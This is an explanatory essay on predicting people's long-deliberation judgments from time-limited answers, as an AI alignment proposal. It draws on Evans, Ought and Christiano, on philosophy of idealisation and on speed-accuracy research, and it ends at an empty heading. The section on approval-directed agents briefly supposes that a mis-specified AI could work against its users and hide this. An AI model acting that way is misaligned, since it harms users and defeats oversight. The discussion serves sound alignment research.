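# Predicting what a person would conclude after long deliberation, from answers given in limited time

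## The proposal and the missing check

People often change their answers after long thought. One proposal in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems act as people intend, is to train a machine-learning model on answers that people gave in limited time and use it to predict what they would conclude after far more thought. An AI system could then act on the predicted conclusion. But nobody has the long-considered answers to compare the predictions with.

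Suppose a city councillor, Ana, has to rate a plan to close the main shopping street to cars, on a scale from 0 (terrible) to 1 (excellent). After 30 seconds she gives it 0.70. After 10 minutes she has remembered the delivery vans and the bus route, and she lowers her rating to 0.55. If she worked on the question for 1,000 hours, about half a year of full-time work, she could read about other cities that tried it, interview shopkeepers, commission a traffic count, and change her mind about what a town centre is for. Her final rating might be 0.9 or 0.1, but she has other things to do and will never put in the 1,000 hours.

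Some notation helps to keep these answers apart:

- q is the question, together with any background text that comes with it.
- u is the person who answers.
- T is the thinking time: how long the person may work on the question before answering, with the stated tools and help.
- h(q, u, T) is the timed judgment: the answer that this person gives to this question after this thinking time.

So h(street plan, Ana, 30 seconds) is 0.70 and h(street plan, Ana, 10 minutes) is 0.55, while h(street plan, Ana, 1,000 hours) is blank. The notation is adapted from *Predicting Human Deliberative Judgments with Machine Learning* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and colleagues, 2018), which allows only three values for time, corresponding to fast, medium and slow judgments. Here T can be any length of time, such as an hour or a year. A hat marks a prediction, so ĥ(q, u, T) is the estimate of h(q, u, T) from a model called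 the predictor.

The aim is to predict Ana's answer, which may differ from the correct one. In his workshop slides *Predicting Slow Judgment*, Owain Evans, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, grants that one might prefer to predict whether a statement is true. He replies that the judgments of real interest depend on preferences, which are not objectively true or false. Judging the street plan also depends on preferences. A traffic count can settle how many cars would take another route, but not how much a quiet street is worth to the people who live there.

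### Why the long answer matters

An AI system that chooses among actions needs a way to score them. Quick human approval is easy to collect, but it includes the mistakes people make when they judge quickly. Evans and colleagues give the example of a student who looks for lectures on a video site. If the site ranks lectures by clicks and likes, the ranking mostly reflects what viewers thought at a glance. The student would prefer the opinion of someone who had tracked down the sources and checked the facts. Quick and careful judgments often agree, as they would about an inaudible lecture, but a lecture that looks useful can turn out to be full of errors.

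A score's errors matter more when a system uses the score to choose actions. Evans lists quick judgments, advertising revenue and stock prices as signals that are easy to measure and correlate with slow judgment. He expects that a system which optimises them will do well at first and then drift away from what people would approve on reflection. This is because selecting for high scores also selects for errors that raise them. Suppose each quick rating equals the slow rating plus some error. A system that picks the best-rated of ten actions will usually find a decent one. If it searches ten million, it will tend to pick an action whose rating is greatly inflated by error. Longer thought reduces some errors, but the system will still select for those that remain after the 1,000 hours.

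Collecting the long judgments directly would take too much time. Ought, a research organisation that worked with Evans, estimates in *Predicting Slow Judgments* that a single slow judgment could take five hours of deliberation and research. At that rate, a million training examples would take five million hours, or about 2,500 years of one person's full-time work. If each judgment took 1,000 hours, even a thousand examples would take 500 years. A working system also needs judgments about the actions it is currently considering, including most of those it will reject.

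A predictor would remove the wait for a person to deliberate. Evans's standard is that optimising for slow judgments should be competitive with optimising for easily collected signals. The resulting system should run about as fast, need a training set of similar size, and not take 20 times longer to train. Evans and colleagues also see a larger potential benefit, because a system that made thousands of human-like slow judgments per second could have abilities well beyond any person's, while people could still interpret what it did.

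### Where the idea comes from

The proposal grew out of AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano's work on what he calls approval-directed agents. For each available action, such an agent estimates the rating a human overseer would give after considering the action at length, then takes the action with the highest expected rating. The usual alternative is to give a system a goal and let it choose whatever actions achieve it, which requires somebody to specify the right goal. With approval direction, the overseer only has to judge actions and can keep correcting the system, since the overseer approves of those corrections. Christiano also argued that mistakes in the set-up would tend to do less harm, because careless ratings produce a half-hearted assistant, whereas a slightly wrong goal can produce a system that works against its users and hides that it is doing so.

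The overseer's judgment limits how well the agent can act, because an action has to look good to both of them. If the overseer plays chess badly, the agent will make the moves that look good to a bad player, even if it could find better ones. Longer deliberation by the overseer raises this limit, and because the deliberation is only predicted, the extra hours require almost no additional resources.

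Christiano worried that very long deliberation might change a person's priorities or lead them to care less about the real world. He thought a few hours much safer, because a few hours at a desk are close to ordinary life and easier to predict. In separate work, he defined considered judgment as, roughly, the answers a person would still give after reconsidering them with those answers available. This is one possible target for a predictor.

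Evans turned the idea into a machine-learning problem. His agent takes the action with the highest approval after slow judgment, "e.g. thinking for 5 days", which weighs short-term progress on the task along with safety constraints and long-term considerations. He lists Christiano's "Turning reflection up to 11" as related work, next to AlphaGo, the Go-playing program in which a neural network learned to imitate a much slower search through possible moves. A fast model can learn to reproduce the results of a slow process, but AlphaGo's developers could run the slow search whenever they wanted more examples, and nobody can get another half a year of Ana's attention for each new example.

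In Evans's example, a person called Alice judges Mitt Romney's claim that he cut the government of Massachusetts. She gives it a 50% chance of being true after 20 seconds, 40% after 60 seconds, 20% after 320 and 25% after 540. After long research she puts it at 0%. Data like this can be arranged in a table with a row for each question and a column for each thinking time. Evans planned to collect many quick answers and few of the slowest ones, so that a model could learn from the few complete rows how the quick answers relate to the slow one. In the proposal discussed here, the last column is empty, so the model has no example of what it should output.

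### Training data, held-out data and extrapolation

Machine learning fits a model to examples, called the training data. Each example here consists of a question, a person, a thinking time and the answer the person gave. During training, a program adjusts the model's internal numbers until its outputs come close to the recorded answers.

A close fit to those answers proves little on its own, because a model can memorise them. Developers therefore set some examples aside before training, and low error on this held-out data is the usual evidence that the model has learned something general. Evans and colleagues, for instance, drew their test set at random from the answers they had collected, including slow ones, so that they could compare every prediction with a real answer.

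The conclusions such a test supports depend on where the new cases lie. Suppose the data contain answers at 30 seconds, 2 minutes and 10 minutes. Predicting an answer at 5 minutes is interpolation, because the new thinking time lies between times for which the model has examples. Predicting an answer at 1,000 hours is extrapolation, because that time lies far outside them. Extrapolation is one case of distribution shift, in which the cases in use differ systematically from the cases in training. Here, more than the value of T would change. In 10 minutes Ana can think and perhaps look something up. In 1,000 hours she can also run experiments, consult experts and reconsider her approach to the question, all of which Evans counts as part of slow judgment. A data set that stops at 10 minutes contains hardly any of this additional work.

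Two quantities give the size of the gap. The training limit is the longest thinking time for which the training data contain answers, and the target time is the much longer one whose answer is wanted. Their quotient is the extrapolation ratio. With a training limit of 10 minutes and a target time of 1,000 hours,

extrapolation ratio = (1,000 × 60 minutes) / (10 minutes) = 6,000.

Thinking time has to double about 12.6 times to grow by that factor, since log₂ 6,000 ≈ 12.6. Shorter targets are a good deal nearer:

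| Target time | Extrapolation ratio | Doublings past 10 minutes |
|---|---:|---:|
| 3 hours | 18 | 4.2 |
| 40 hours (five eight-hour days) | 240 | 7.9 |
| 1,000 hours | 6,000 | 12.6 |

The data cover 30 seconds to 10 minutes, which is 4.3 doublings of time. Extrapolating from 10 minutes to three hours would add about as many doublings again, and extrapolating from 10 minutes to the 1,000-hour target would add about three times as many.

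Counting in doublings is reasonable if early minutes change an answer more than later ones do, and studies of timed answers often make each time limit a multiple of the one before for this reason. But it makes the extrapolation look smaller than it is. The last doubling alone, from 500 to 1,000 hours, adds 3,000 times as much thinking time as went into the longest answer in the training data.

There is still a case for trying. Evans and colleagues compare human thought to an "anytime" algorithm, which can be stopped at any moment and gives better answers the longer it runs. If Ana's early answers are rough versions of her later ones, they help predict what she will conclude. But Evans and colleagues also note that a person halfway through a long calculation may have no idea of the answer. Some policy questions are probably like that too, because one fact found in the third month can overturn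 everything before it.

### The outcome that never arrives

People trust an ordinary predictor because somebody has compared its predictions with what happened. They can check a weather forecast for tomorrow by waiting a day, and even a forecast for 2050 by waiting until then. But waiting will not let anyone check a prediction of Ana's 1,000-hour rating, because she is not going to do the work that would produce it.

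The standard measure of error shows exactly what is missing. For N pairs of a question and a person, the mean squared error at thinking time T is

E(T) = (1/N) × Σ [h(q, u, T) − ĥ(q, u, T)]².

At 10 minutes, both terms inside the brackets are known, so anyone with the data can compute E. At 1,000 hours, the predictor still produces ĥ for every pair, but nobody has recorded h, the long-deliberation answer, for any of them. E therefore cannot be computed.

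The predictor's own confidence can't replace the missing check, because outcomes are also needed to test whether that confidence is well calibrated. A system is well calibrated if about 80% of the statements to which it gives a probability of 80% turn out true, and likewise for other probabilities. Ought wanted systems that stay well calibrated under distribution shift, so that a system given something unlike its training data becomes less certain and consults a human or takes a safe default action. This would be valuable in a predictor of long deliberation, but without the outcomes, a predictor that is calibrated at 10 minutes may or may not be calibrated at 1,000 hours.

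With a target of three hours, a developer could pay for a few of the missing answers by having people deliberate in full on a random 1% of the questions, then compare these answers with the predictions. For a system that makes 1,000 decisions a day, this would take 30 hours of human work a day. With a target of 1,000 hours, the same audit would take 10,000 hours for each day of operation, or five years of one person's full-time work. A rich sponsor might still pay for a handful of long answers, and they would be well worth having. They would also move the training limit to 1,000 hours, and the problem would return for any longer target. No budget could provide answers for a target of a million hours, which is longer than a human lifetime.

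It helps to keep three questions apart: whether the target is well defined, whether the predictor hits it, and whether anyone could tell.

The target is well defined if there is a fact about what Ana would say after 1,000 hours. But her answer may depend on which study she reads first, whom she talks to, or how she feels in the last week. If such small differences lead to 0.9 on one run and 0.1 on another, "Ana's long-deliberation answer" does not yet refer to a single number. One could specify the conditions more tightly or predict the whole spread of possible answers, but more training data would not settle which to do.

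Whether the predictor predicts the target accurately depends on E(1,000 hours). If the target is well defined, E has a value even though nobody can compute it, and that value might be small. The missing check therefore does not show that the predictor is wrong. People's views may develop so regularly that ten minutes of evidence is enough, and a capable model may have learned the pattern.

Even when a predictor is excellent, there may be no way to tell. Suppose two models match Ana's answers equally well at every thinking time up to 10 minutes, but for 1,000 hours one outputs 0.9 and the other 0.1. At least one of them is badly wrong, and a developer can't tell which from held-out answers given in the first 10 minutes. To prefer one model, the developer needs some further reason, independent of the answer itself, to believe that it extends the pattern of her thinking correctly.

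## Deciding which long-deliberation answer is meant

"What Ana would say after 1,000 hours" could refer to more than one answer, because the phrase leaves out most of the circumstances in which she would do the thinking. Anyone who wants to predict her answer has to specify those circumstances first.

### Filling in the circumstances

Half a year of work on town centres would change Ana. We could let those changes build up, or imagine that a fresh copy of today's Ana takes over her notes every morning. Her schedule matters too, because a tired person abandons lines of thought that a rested one would finish. She could work 125 eight-hour days with weekends off, or about 62 sixteen-hour days on little sleep.

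She might work alone or argue the plan through with colleagues. With a library and a telephone she can learn what happened in other towns, but she will know how many vans use the street only if somebody counts them. Someone also has to decide which influences to keep away from her. Bribes and threats are easy to rule out, but a persuasive campaigner is harder to decide about. Hearing the best argument for a view is part of thinking about it, yet some campaigners might talk her into nearly anything.

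Even the wording of a question can change a person's answer. *On The Epistemic Value of Reflection* (Ambardekar, 2024) describes an experiment in which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky asked people to choose between responses to an epidemic. People avoided risk when the options were described in terms of lives saved and took risks when they were described in terms of deaths, although the expected outcome was the same. Long deliberation might remove such an effect, or Ana might spend 1,000 hours developing arguments from a preference that the wording gave her.

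Let c be the full list of conditions, so the target is h_c(q, u, T). Even with c fixed, she could end up at 0.9 or 0.1 depending on the order in which she reads the studies. If the two are equally likely, her average is 0.5, a rating she would never give. A predictor trained to minimise squared error would still output 0.5, because its expected squared error would be 0.4² = 0.16, compared with (0² + 0.8²)/2 = 0.32 for predicting either of her real answers. So we also have to specify whether the target is one number or the whole distribution.

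Two fair-looking sets of conditions can lead to opposite answers. Suppose that in both, Ana is rested, has the same reports and hears from the same shopkeepers. In one, she does all her work at a desk. She reads that people who move to car-free streets usually come to love them, decides that this doesn't outweigh the trouble for deliveries, and finishes at 0.2. In the other, she spends some of the hours staying on a car-free street in another city, where she sleeps better and gets talking to the neighbours, and she finishes at 0.8.

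Neither Ana believes anything false. The Ana at the desk could object that the stay had charmed the other Ana into her rating. The other Ana could reply that nobody learns what quiet is like from a survey. Choosing between their ratings requires deciding whether the stay taught her about the street or changed her tastes, and more data about Ana would not settle that.

### A fixed time, a limit or a stable answer

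The simplest target is Ana's answer after a fixed time, such as 1,000 hours. Once c is settled, this target exists, at least as a distribution. But the number of hours is arbitrary. If Ana would say 0.8 after 1,000 hours and 0.3 after 2,000, it is hard to explain why the earlier rating should count. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith compares the search for a long enough deliberation to a contest to name the largest number. If somebody proposes ten copies of him thinking for a thousand years, he wonders why not a hundred copies, or a billion years.

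One could avoid choosing a particular deliberation time by predicting the limit of Ana's answers as her thinking time grows. A rating L is the limit if, for every margin ε > 0, there is a time after which her rating always stays within ε of L. Her answers may have no limit. Suppose Ana reverses her view every time her total thinking time doubles, so that she is at 0.9 after 250 hours, 0.1 after 500 and 0.9 again after 1,000. The reversals come further apart, and for long stretches she seems to have made up her mind, but her answers never converge. Experiments can show whether people's answers settle over the times tested, but they cannot rule out a later reversal. A limit also requires imagining that Ana never dies, and it is unclear how closely the opinions of an immortal Ana would relate to those of the actual councillor.

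Christiano defines considered judgment by the stability of a person's answers rather than the length of her deliberation. She gets only a few days for each question, but she can consult her own considered answers to all the other questions.

### How considered judgment works

Christiano gives the definition in Arbital's *Implementing our considered judgment*, an article on a website for technical explanations. He starts from the fact that the answer to a complicated question depends on the answers to many others. Whether to close the street depends on whether the shops would lose trade, which depends on how their customers travel, and so on. Ana would do better if she had the right answers to these before she began. The definition builds in this help:

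1. Store every question and every answer as a computer file of at most one gigabyte. There are then finitely many of each.
2. Let J be any function that takes a question and immediately returns an answer. For now it may return nonsense.
3. Give Ana a question Q and a few days. She can write programs, talk to a friend, run an experiment, and put questions to J. At the end she writes down her answer.
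4. Imagine the same Ana spending the same few days on every other possible question. Her answers together make up a new function, R(J).
5. J reflects her considered judgment when J = R(J). For every question, the answer that J returns is then the one Ana would write after consulting J.

Christiano expects R(J) to be in some sense at least as good as J, because Ana can ignore J when it is useless. When R(J) equals J, further reflection of this kind changes nothing.

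Under this arrangement, a few days can be enough to answer much harder questions. Suppose Ana wants to know whether White can force a win from some position in chess. She asks J about every position that the next move could produce. If it is White's turn, White can force a win if at least one of those positions is a win for White. If it is Black's turn, all of them must be. Ana can judge finished games without help. Working back from finished games, she would be right about every position, provided she keeps track of draws, even though nobody could analyse chess in a few days.

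If each answer draws on three sub-questions, down to ten levels below the original, the final answer rests on 88,573 separate stretches of thought, or more than 700 years' worth at three days each. Yet no Ana in the process ages more than a few days. This avoids some of the drift in values that Christiano feared from very long deliberation.

### Why a stable answer exists, and why that is not enough

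Christiano shows that some J satisfies J = R(J) by letting J answer at random, with fixed probabilities, and applying Brouwer's fixed-point theorem. By this theorem, any continuous map from a closed, bounded and convex set to itself leaves at least one point unchanged. A randomised J is a finite list of probabilities, and the set of these lists is closed, bounded and convex. R is continuous because Ana has time for only a limited number of questions, so a small change in J's probabilities makes only a small change in the probabilities of her answers. Therefore at least one randomised J satisfies J = R(J).

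This guarantees little, as a single yes-or-no question shows. Suppose Ana is asked whether to close the street, and she asks J the same question. Let p be the probability that J answers yes.

| What Ana does with J's answer | Her probability of saying yes | Stable values of p |
|---|---|---|
| She contradicts it | 1 − p | 0.5 only |
| She copies it | p | every value from 0 to 1 |
| She tosses a coin: on heads she copies it, on tails she says yes with probability 0.4 | 0.5p + 0.2 | 0.4 only |

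If Ana contradicts J, there is no stable answer without randomness, because she turns every yes into a no and every no into a yes. With randomness, the stable answer is yes or no with equal probability. If she copies J, every answer is stable, because nobody has done any thinking. With the coin toss, the stable answer is unique, but it is only as good as the view she falls back on. Copying can also happen by accident. Chess positions can recur, and if Ana overlooks this, her verdict on a position may depend on itself. Christiano points out that a drawn position could then consistently count as either a win or a loss.

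The quality of the answers depends on how the person uses her few days. Christiano says that a four-year-old would probably judge political economy no better after deliberation than at first reaction, and that his own judgment would also be poor if he had only a few seconds per question. He hopes that an adult with a few days has crossed a threshold, because an adult knows to ask "How should I approach this question?" and has time to use the answer. He calls deliberation that has crossed this threshold universal, and thinks there is a good chance that ours has. The contrast seems clear to him in chess, where the child would still play terribly with this help and the adult would probably play perfectly.

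Chess only partly supports Christiano's argument. The rules of chess define when a game is over, but a question about what a town centre is for has no equivalent of checkmate to work back from. A smarter being might also view our process as we view the child's. Christiano grants that without universality our answers would probably be wrong too, but he expects our considered judgment would still be much wiser than we are.

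Christiano also worries that a stable answer could be harmful. Suppose that anyone who read a certain text V would then answer whatever question they were working on with V. A function J that always returned V would satisfy J = R(J). Christiano thinks this extreme case is unlikely, because some questions are easy enough to answer directly and there may be no such text. He worries more about milder versions. If Ana searches through every possible argument for the most convincing one, she may find one that is very persuasive but false, and the mistake will spread to the answers that depend on it.

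Christiano replies in the Arbital article that checking takes little effort. Before reading an answer, Ana can ask J whether anything in it might mislead her. She can repeat a comparison in several ways, or divide the work into very small steps. The result depends on whether the checks remove errors faster than they introduce them. If each round of checking removes half the errors in an answer and adds one new one, the answer ends up with about two errors, however many it had at first. If each round removes a tenth and adds five, it ends up with about 50. Christiano's intuition is that careful people remove errors faster than they add them, but he gives no measurements. If they don't, he would allow only sets of questions in which no answer depends on itself. That would stop an answer from supporting itself, though ordinary mistakes could still spread to the answers that depend on them. He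 also describes a way to train a predictor towards such a J, which is a separate problem from whether J is worth having.

### Whether more thought makes an answer more accurate

Some of the questions Ana has to answer have a correct answer that doesn't depend on her, such as how many cars would start driving past the school. On these questions, her answer after long deliberation deserves more trust than her quick one if it is more often right.

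The philosopher Hilary Kornblith doubts that reflection, meaning stepping back to assess one's own beliefs and the reasons for them, does much for accuracy. Nagel (2024), in *Reflection, confabulation, and reasoning*, quotes him as saying that it often makes us more confident while being "almost useless for improving our reliability". In Ambardekar's reconstruction, Kornblith has two reasons for this view. The first is that people often don't know why they believe what they believe. In a 1977 study by Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson, people chose the stockings at the right-hand end of a display four times as often as those at the left, then explained their choice by the knit or the workmanship. The second is that when people review their evidence, they mostly defend what they already think. They remember the supporting evidence better and search for new evidence in ways that favour their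 side.

If Kornblith is right, 1,000 hours alone at a desk might do little more than make Ana confident in her tentative answer of 0.55. Her long-deliberation answer would then be easy to predict, but there would be little reason to predict it. His doubts apply less when she gathers outside facts, because she can learn something unexpected from a traffic count even if she is bad at examining her own beliefs.

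Ambardekar accepts the psychology for the sake of argument but disputes what follows from it. A detective may not know why he suspected the butler, but he can re-examine the evidence and find that it points to the businessman. The studies of people defending their own side concern people who reflect alone, and people are much better at finding fault with someone else's reasoning. In one experiment, researchers showed participants their own arguments as if someone else had written them, and more than half of those who believed this rejected the arguments. On three short puzzles with tempting wrong answers, 83% of people working alone miss at least one, but in the results that Ambardekar cites, nobody in groups of three or more missed any. Nagel reports that small groups also do far better than lone reasoners on a well-known logic puzzle, even when the members start by arguing over which of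 two wrong solutions is right.

The puzzles have answers that people recognise once somebody explains them, but a street plan may not. Ambardekar gives an example closer to Ana's work, in which residents, police, engineers and accountants met about muggings in a neighbourhood of New Haven. They started with the idea of a parked police car and settled on solar lamps on a bridge, which he says worked remarkably well. But he claims only that the case against solitary reflection doesn't apply to discussion. He leaves open whether discussion is reliable overall, and notes that groups of like-minded people tend to become more extreme. This is a reason for the specification to let Ana argue with people who moderately disagree with her. But her answer will then depend on them too, so the predictor has to anticipate a series of meetings.

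### Whether the long answer settles what is valuable

Kornblith's doubts depend on there being a truth that reflection might miss. There may be no such truth about how much Ana should value a quiet street, apart from what she would conclude herself. *Subjectivism and Idealization* (Sobel, 2009) discusses the philosopher David Enoch's comparison with a watch. Putting a new battery in a watch makes sense because the time doesn't depend on what the watch shows. If the time were whatever the watch showed, a new battery would be no improvement. Likewise, if Ana's opinion determines how much the quiet is worth to her, Enoch would ask why her opinion after 1,000 hours should count for more than her opinion now.

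Sobel answers that a desire based on false beliefs is, in a sense, not a desire for the real option. He imagines a woman who longs to marry her high-school sweetheart without knowing that they are incompatible. She wants the marriage she imagines, which isn't available. Information matters because it shows her what she is choosing, even if there is no correct choice to discover. This is a good reason for Ana to find out what the closed street would be like. But it justifies extra hours only as long as they improve her picture of the street, and some of the 1,000 hours might change her tastes without improving that picture.

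Some philosophers say that what is good for a person is what she would want if she were fully informed about every option. Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, argues that this is unworkable. Suppose that to compare lives fairly, someone had to know what each possible first kiss would be like. After experiencing a few, she could no longer experience the next as someone who had never kissed anyone. Rosati (1995), in *Full Information Accounts of the Good*, similarly questions whether anyone could have an accurate sense of all her options together. Sobel also says, in a passage that Murphy (1999) quotes, that the limitations that full information removes help shape how we value things.

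These objections concern value. A person can't combine a hundred ways of life without losing something, as an engineer can with traffic figures from a hundred towns. The objections apply most strongly to an Ana who thinks forever or knows everything. After 1,000 hours she would still be an ordinary person with gaps in her knowledge, but she could no longer see the street as a shopper who had never thought about it would, and most of the people who use it will be shoppers of that kind.

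Requiring full information also raises the problem of how we could know what the answer would be. The problem is sharpest for ideal observer theories, which hold that an action is right if an all-knowing observer would approve of it. Critics object that no human can take up that observer's standpoint. Kawall (2006), in *On the Moral Epistemology of Ideal Observer Theories*, replies that we can predict the observer's reactions without taking up its standpoint, just as a biologist with good methods can predict how a bat will react without being able to echolocate. Kawall thinks we have good methods for moral questions too. We can gather the relevant facts, correct for bias, and look at people of admirable character, such as Dorothy Day, who opened a house for the homeless in New York in 1933. He sees no reason to think that more knowledge would have turned her against that work.

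Kawall's reply helps the proposal in one respect, since a predictor needn't deliberate as Ana would to predict her conclusion correctly. But biologists can find out which of their methods work by watching bats, and nobody can watch an ideal observer or Ana after 1,000 hours of deliberation. Kawall claims that our predictions can amount to knowledge if our methods are in fact reliable, even when we can't be certain that they are. A developer about to act on a prediction would still want some evidence that the methods are reliable. Kawall's reply also doesn't answer the objection about first kisses, because there is no reaction to predict if no one could have the full standpoint.

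Carlsmith asks what makes one way of idealising a person the right one, a question that would remain even if every prediction were perfect. Information alone won't settle it, because somebody who knew every fact about the street would still have to weigh quiet against trade. A fully informed being might also be very strange. Carlsmith imagines a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy, who urges him to fill the world with patterns of light he can't understand instead of happy puppies. Ana's present preferences don't settle the question either, because she may be as torn about how to deliberate as she is about the street, or favour a method that would keep her permanently deceived. Appealing to the method she would choose after ideal deliberation is circular, much like using the best voting system to choose the best voting system. A brainwashed Ana might well endorse her brainwashing.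 Considered judgment has the same problem, because an answer can survive all the reconsideration it recommends and still seem disastrous to today's Ana.

On a factual question, one can in principle avoid the circularity by preferring whichever method gets the car count right. On a question of value, Carlsmith thinks we may have to hope that different methods agree, or accept some vagueness. He expects much agreement on extreme cases, since hardly any plausible version of him would devote its resources to eating bricks. Beyond that, he would treat his idealised selves as advisers whose advice he is free to refuse.

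For the street plan, this suggests predicting Ana's answer under many reasonable sets of conditions. If her final answer is above 0.7 in all of them, it hardly matters which set the developer had in mind. If it is 0.2 at the desk and 0.8 after the stay, someone has to choose between those conditions before there is a single answer to predict. Ana as she is today has a better claim to make that choice than the developer does.

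## How people's answers change with thinking time

Even after someone has chosen the conditions for Ana's deliberation, the predictor can extrapolate beyond the training limit only if her answers develop in a regular pattern. Psychologists have looked for such patterns for more than a century, mostly with tasks that take a few seconds. On those tasks, extra time helps a great deal at first and then stops helping. There are far fewer measurements for questions like Ana's, and they don't all agree.

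### The speed-accuracy curve

In 1911 the psychologist V. A. C. Henmon showed people two lines of slightly different length and asked which was longer. He sorted the answers by how long they took and found that accuracy varied systematically with time. *The speed-accuracy tradeoff* (Heitz, 2014) traces the research from there to experiments in which psychologists control how long people take to answer.

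One common method uses a signal. A woman has just read a list of words, a new word appears, and she has to say whether it was on the list. She must answer as soon as she gets the signal, which may come anywhere from about 0.1 to 3 seconds after the word. Franck and Wagers (2020), in *Hierarchical structure and memory mechanisms in agreement attraction*, describe the typical result. At first people do no better than chance, then they improve quickly, and finally they reach a level that more time doesn't raise. Psychologists summarise this with a curve:

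accuracy(t) = L(1 − exp(−b(t − d))) for t > d, and 0 before that.

Here t is the thinking time in seconds. Accuracy is in units called d′ ("d-prime", unrelated to the d in the formula), which measure how well someone tells two kinds of item apart. Guessing scores 0, and a score of 2 corresponds to about 84% correct answers if the person doesn't lean towards either answer. The other letters describe the person and the task:

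- d is the delay before her answers are any better than guesses.
- b is the rate at which she improves after that. The gap between her accuracy and its ceiling halves every 0.69/b seconds.
- L is the ceiling, the accuracy she approaches with more time.

Suppose d is 0.3 seconds, b is 2 per second and L is 2. She guesses for the first 0.3 seconds, then scores 1.0 at 0.65 seconds, 1.5 at 1 second and 1.99 at 3 seconds, which is almost the ceiling of 2.

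Accuracy can rise very steeply at first. In *Humans Optimize Decision-Making by Delaying Decision Onset*, 13 people made judgments about motion on a screen. When the instructions stressed speed, they took 498 milliseconds on average and got 90% right. When the instructions stressed accuracy, they took 593 milliseconds and got 98% right, cutting their errors by four-fifths.

People can differ in one of these parameters and match in the others. Heitz and Engle asked people to name the middle letter in a row such as HHSHH, with deadlines between 0.2 and 0.7 seconds. People with low and high working memory both started at chance and reached about the same maximum accuracy, but those with low working memory improved more slowly. Testing everyone at a single intermediate deadline would have shown only that the group with low working memory was less accurate.

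The leading explanation of the curve is that people gradually gather noisy evidence and answer when the total favours one option strongly enough. A hurried person settles for a smaller total, so a short run of misleading evidence can lead her to the wrong answer. With more time, such runs tend to cancel out. But more time won't help her remember a word that never entered her memory, which is one reason accuracy eventually levels off.

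For 1,000 hours (3,600,000 seconds), the formula gives L, which is almost the same as its result for 3 seconds. This is probably right for a word list, but it would be a poor guess for the street plan, because these experiments keep the evidence fixed, while Ana can use her hours to gather more.

It also matters whether people know in advance how long they have. Heitz distinguishes signals that come without warning from deadlines that people can plan for. One study compared the two using the same people and task, and the curves were surprisingly similar, though accuracy was somewhat lower with signals. But people can't plan much in half a second. If Ana knew she had 1,000 hours, she might spend the first 10 minutes making a reading list, and her opinion at that point would be worth little. If she knew she had only 10 minutes, she would spend them on the delivery vans. Her 10-minute and 1,000-hour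 answers would come from different plans, so the short answer needn't be an early stage of the long one.

### Assigned time and chosen time

Signals and deadlines let the experimenter decide how long each person thinks. Outside the laboratory, people mostly decide for themselves, and they spend longer on hard questions. This can make longer thinking seem to reduce accuracy even when it improves it. Suppose people get 95% of easy questions right after one minute and 97% after ten, and 55% of hard questions right after one minute and 70% after ten. If everybody answers the easy questions after one minute and the hard ones after ten, the records contain only the 95% and the 70%, and accuracy seems to fall by 25 percentage points with more time.

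*Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection* (Anderson, Kleinberg and Mullainathan, 2016) examined amateur chess games from an internet server, using positions with at most six pieces. Computers have solved these positions completely, so the researchers could tell for certain when a move threw away a win or a draw. In games with three minutes per player, people who spent longer on a move blundered more often. Difficult positions take longer and lead to more blunders, so this doesn't show that the players would have done better by moving at once. Difficulty predicted blunders much better than either the player's skill or the time available. According to *Not all Chess960 positions are equally complex* (2025), strong players in fast games think longest when the best move is only about a tenth of a pawn better than the alternatives, and move quickly when it is clearly best.

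*Speed, Quality, and the Optimal Timing of Complex Decisions* (2022) compares each chess player only with herself, which removes the differences between people. But a player still takes longer on hard positions, so an analyst also has to measure each position's difficulty and adjust for it.

Differences between people can be just as misleading. In *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed*, Rand, Greene and Nowak (2012) had people in groups of four decide how much money to put into a common fund, which the experimenters doubled and split equally. The group earns the most if everyone gives everything, but each player earns more by keeping her own money. People who had to decide within 10 seconds gave more than people who had to wait at least 10 seconds. Rand and colleagues concluded that people's first impulse is to cooperate and that reflection makes them more selfish.

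In 2017 a team led by Samantha Bouwmeester published a replication from 21 laboratories. Among participants who kept to the time limits, those under time pressure again gave more than those told to wait, by about 10 percentage points. But about two-thirds of the people under pressure had missed the deadline, while only 7.5% of those told to wait had answered too early. When the team counted everyone according to the limit they had been assigned, the difference was practically zero (−0.4 points).

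Excluding the people who missed the deadline made the two groups differ in ways that random assignment had prevented. People who can decide within 10 seconds may understand the game sooner, or care less about getting it right. A predictor trained only on participants who kept to the time limits would learn that a few seconds of thought makes people less generous. It would then extrapolate that trend to 1,000 hours, even though the trend probably doesn't exist.

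To measure the effect of time, an experimenter has to assign the times at random and keep every participant in the comparison. Sorting the answers by speed afterwards can give a different result, even when everyone had the same instructions. *Fast and slow errors* gives the example of a standard mathematical model of quick decisions. In this model, people told to hurry make more errors, but among answers given under the same instruction, fast ones are no more likely to be wrong than slow ones.

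### Questions with a correct answer

When people have all the evidence in front of them, those told to take more time tend to choose slightly more accurately. In *Intuitive and deliberate decisions can be accounted for by the same cognitive process model*, Forst and Glöckner (2026) asked 128 people to make 60 choices between two stocks. For each choice, participants saw four experts' forecasts and how often each expert had been right before. The researchers told a random half to decide intuitively and as fast as possible, and the rest to reflect and take their time. The intuitive group took 5.6 seconds per choice on average and picked the stock that the evidence favoured 87% of the time. The reflective group took 9.2 seconds and picked it 91% of the time.

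Both groups also seemed to combine the forecasts in the same way. Forst and Glöckner compared several models of the process, and about the same mix of models best described participants under either instruction. This is the most favourable case for a predictor, because the slower answers are a more consistent version of the quick ones. However, the study covers only a few seconds of thinking, and participants could not look for a fifth expert.

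The same experiment shows that assigned and chosen thinking time can relate differently to confidence. The two groups were equally confident, so making people take longer did not change how sure they felt. But across the 60 choices, people felt less sure about those that took longer, with a correlation of −0.71. Someone who saw only this correlation might have thought that deliberation causes doubt.

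Choosing a chess move is harder than choosing between stocks, and haste does more harm. In *Temporal Conditioning for Human Behavioral Cloning in Chess*, Dziwniel and Lu (2026) measured how far human moves in online games fell short of the best move according to a chess engine. Players with more than half of their time left took 4.5 seconds per move on average and lost the equivalent of 0.60 pawns per move. Players with less than 5% left took 1.2 seconds and lost 1.36 pawns.

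Part of this difference could come from the positions, since players tend to run short of time late in a game. Dziwniel and Lu therefore trained a model to predict human moves from the board, the players' ratings and their clocks, then changed only the information about time. On boards where players had under 5% of their time left, they blundered on 11.6% of moves. The model predicted a rate of 11.4% when given the true clock readings and 9.0% when given readings from a relaxed game. So time pressure seems to increase blunders even on the same board, but the players chose how to spend their time. If careless players run short of time more often than careful players with the same rating, some of the apparent effect of the clock could come from their carelessness.

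### Questions of judgment

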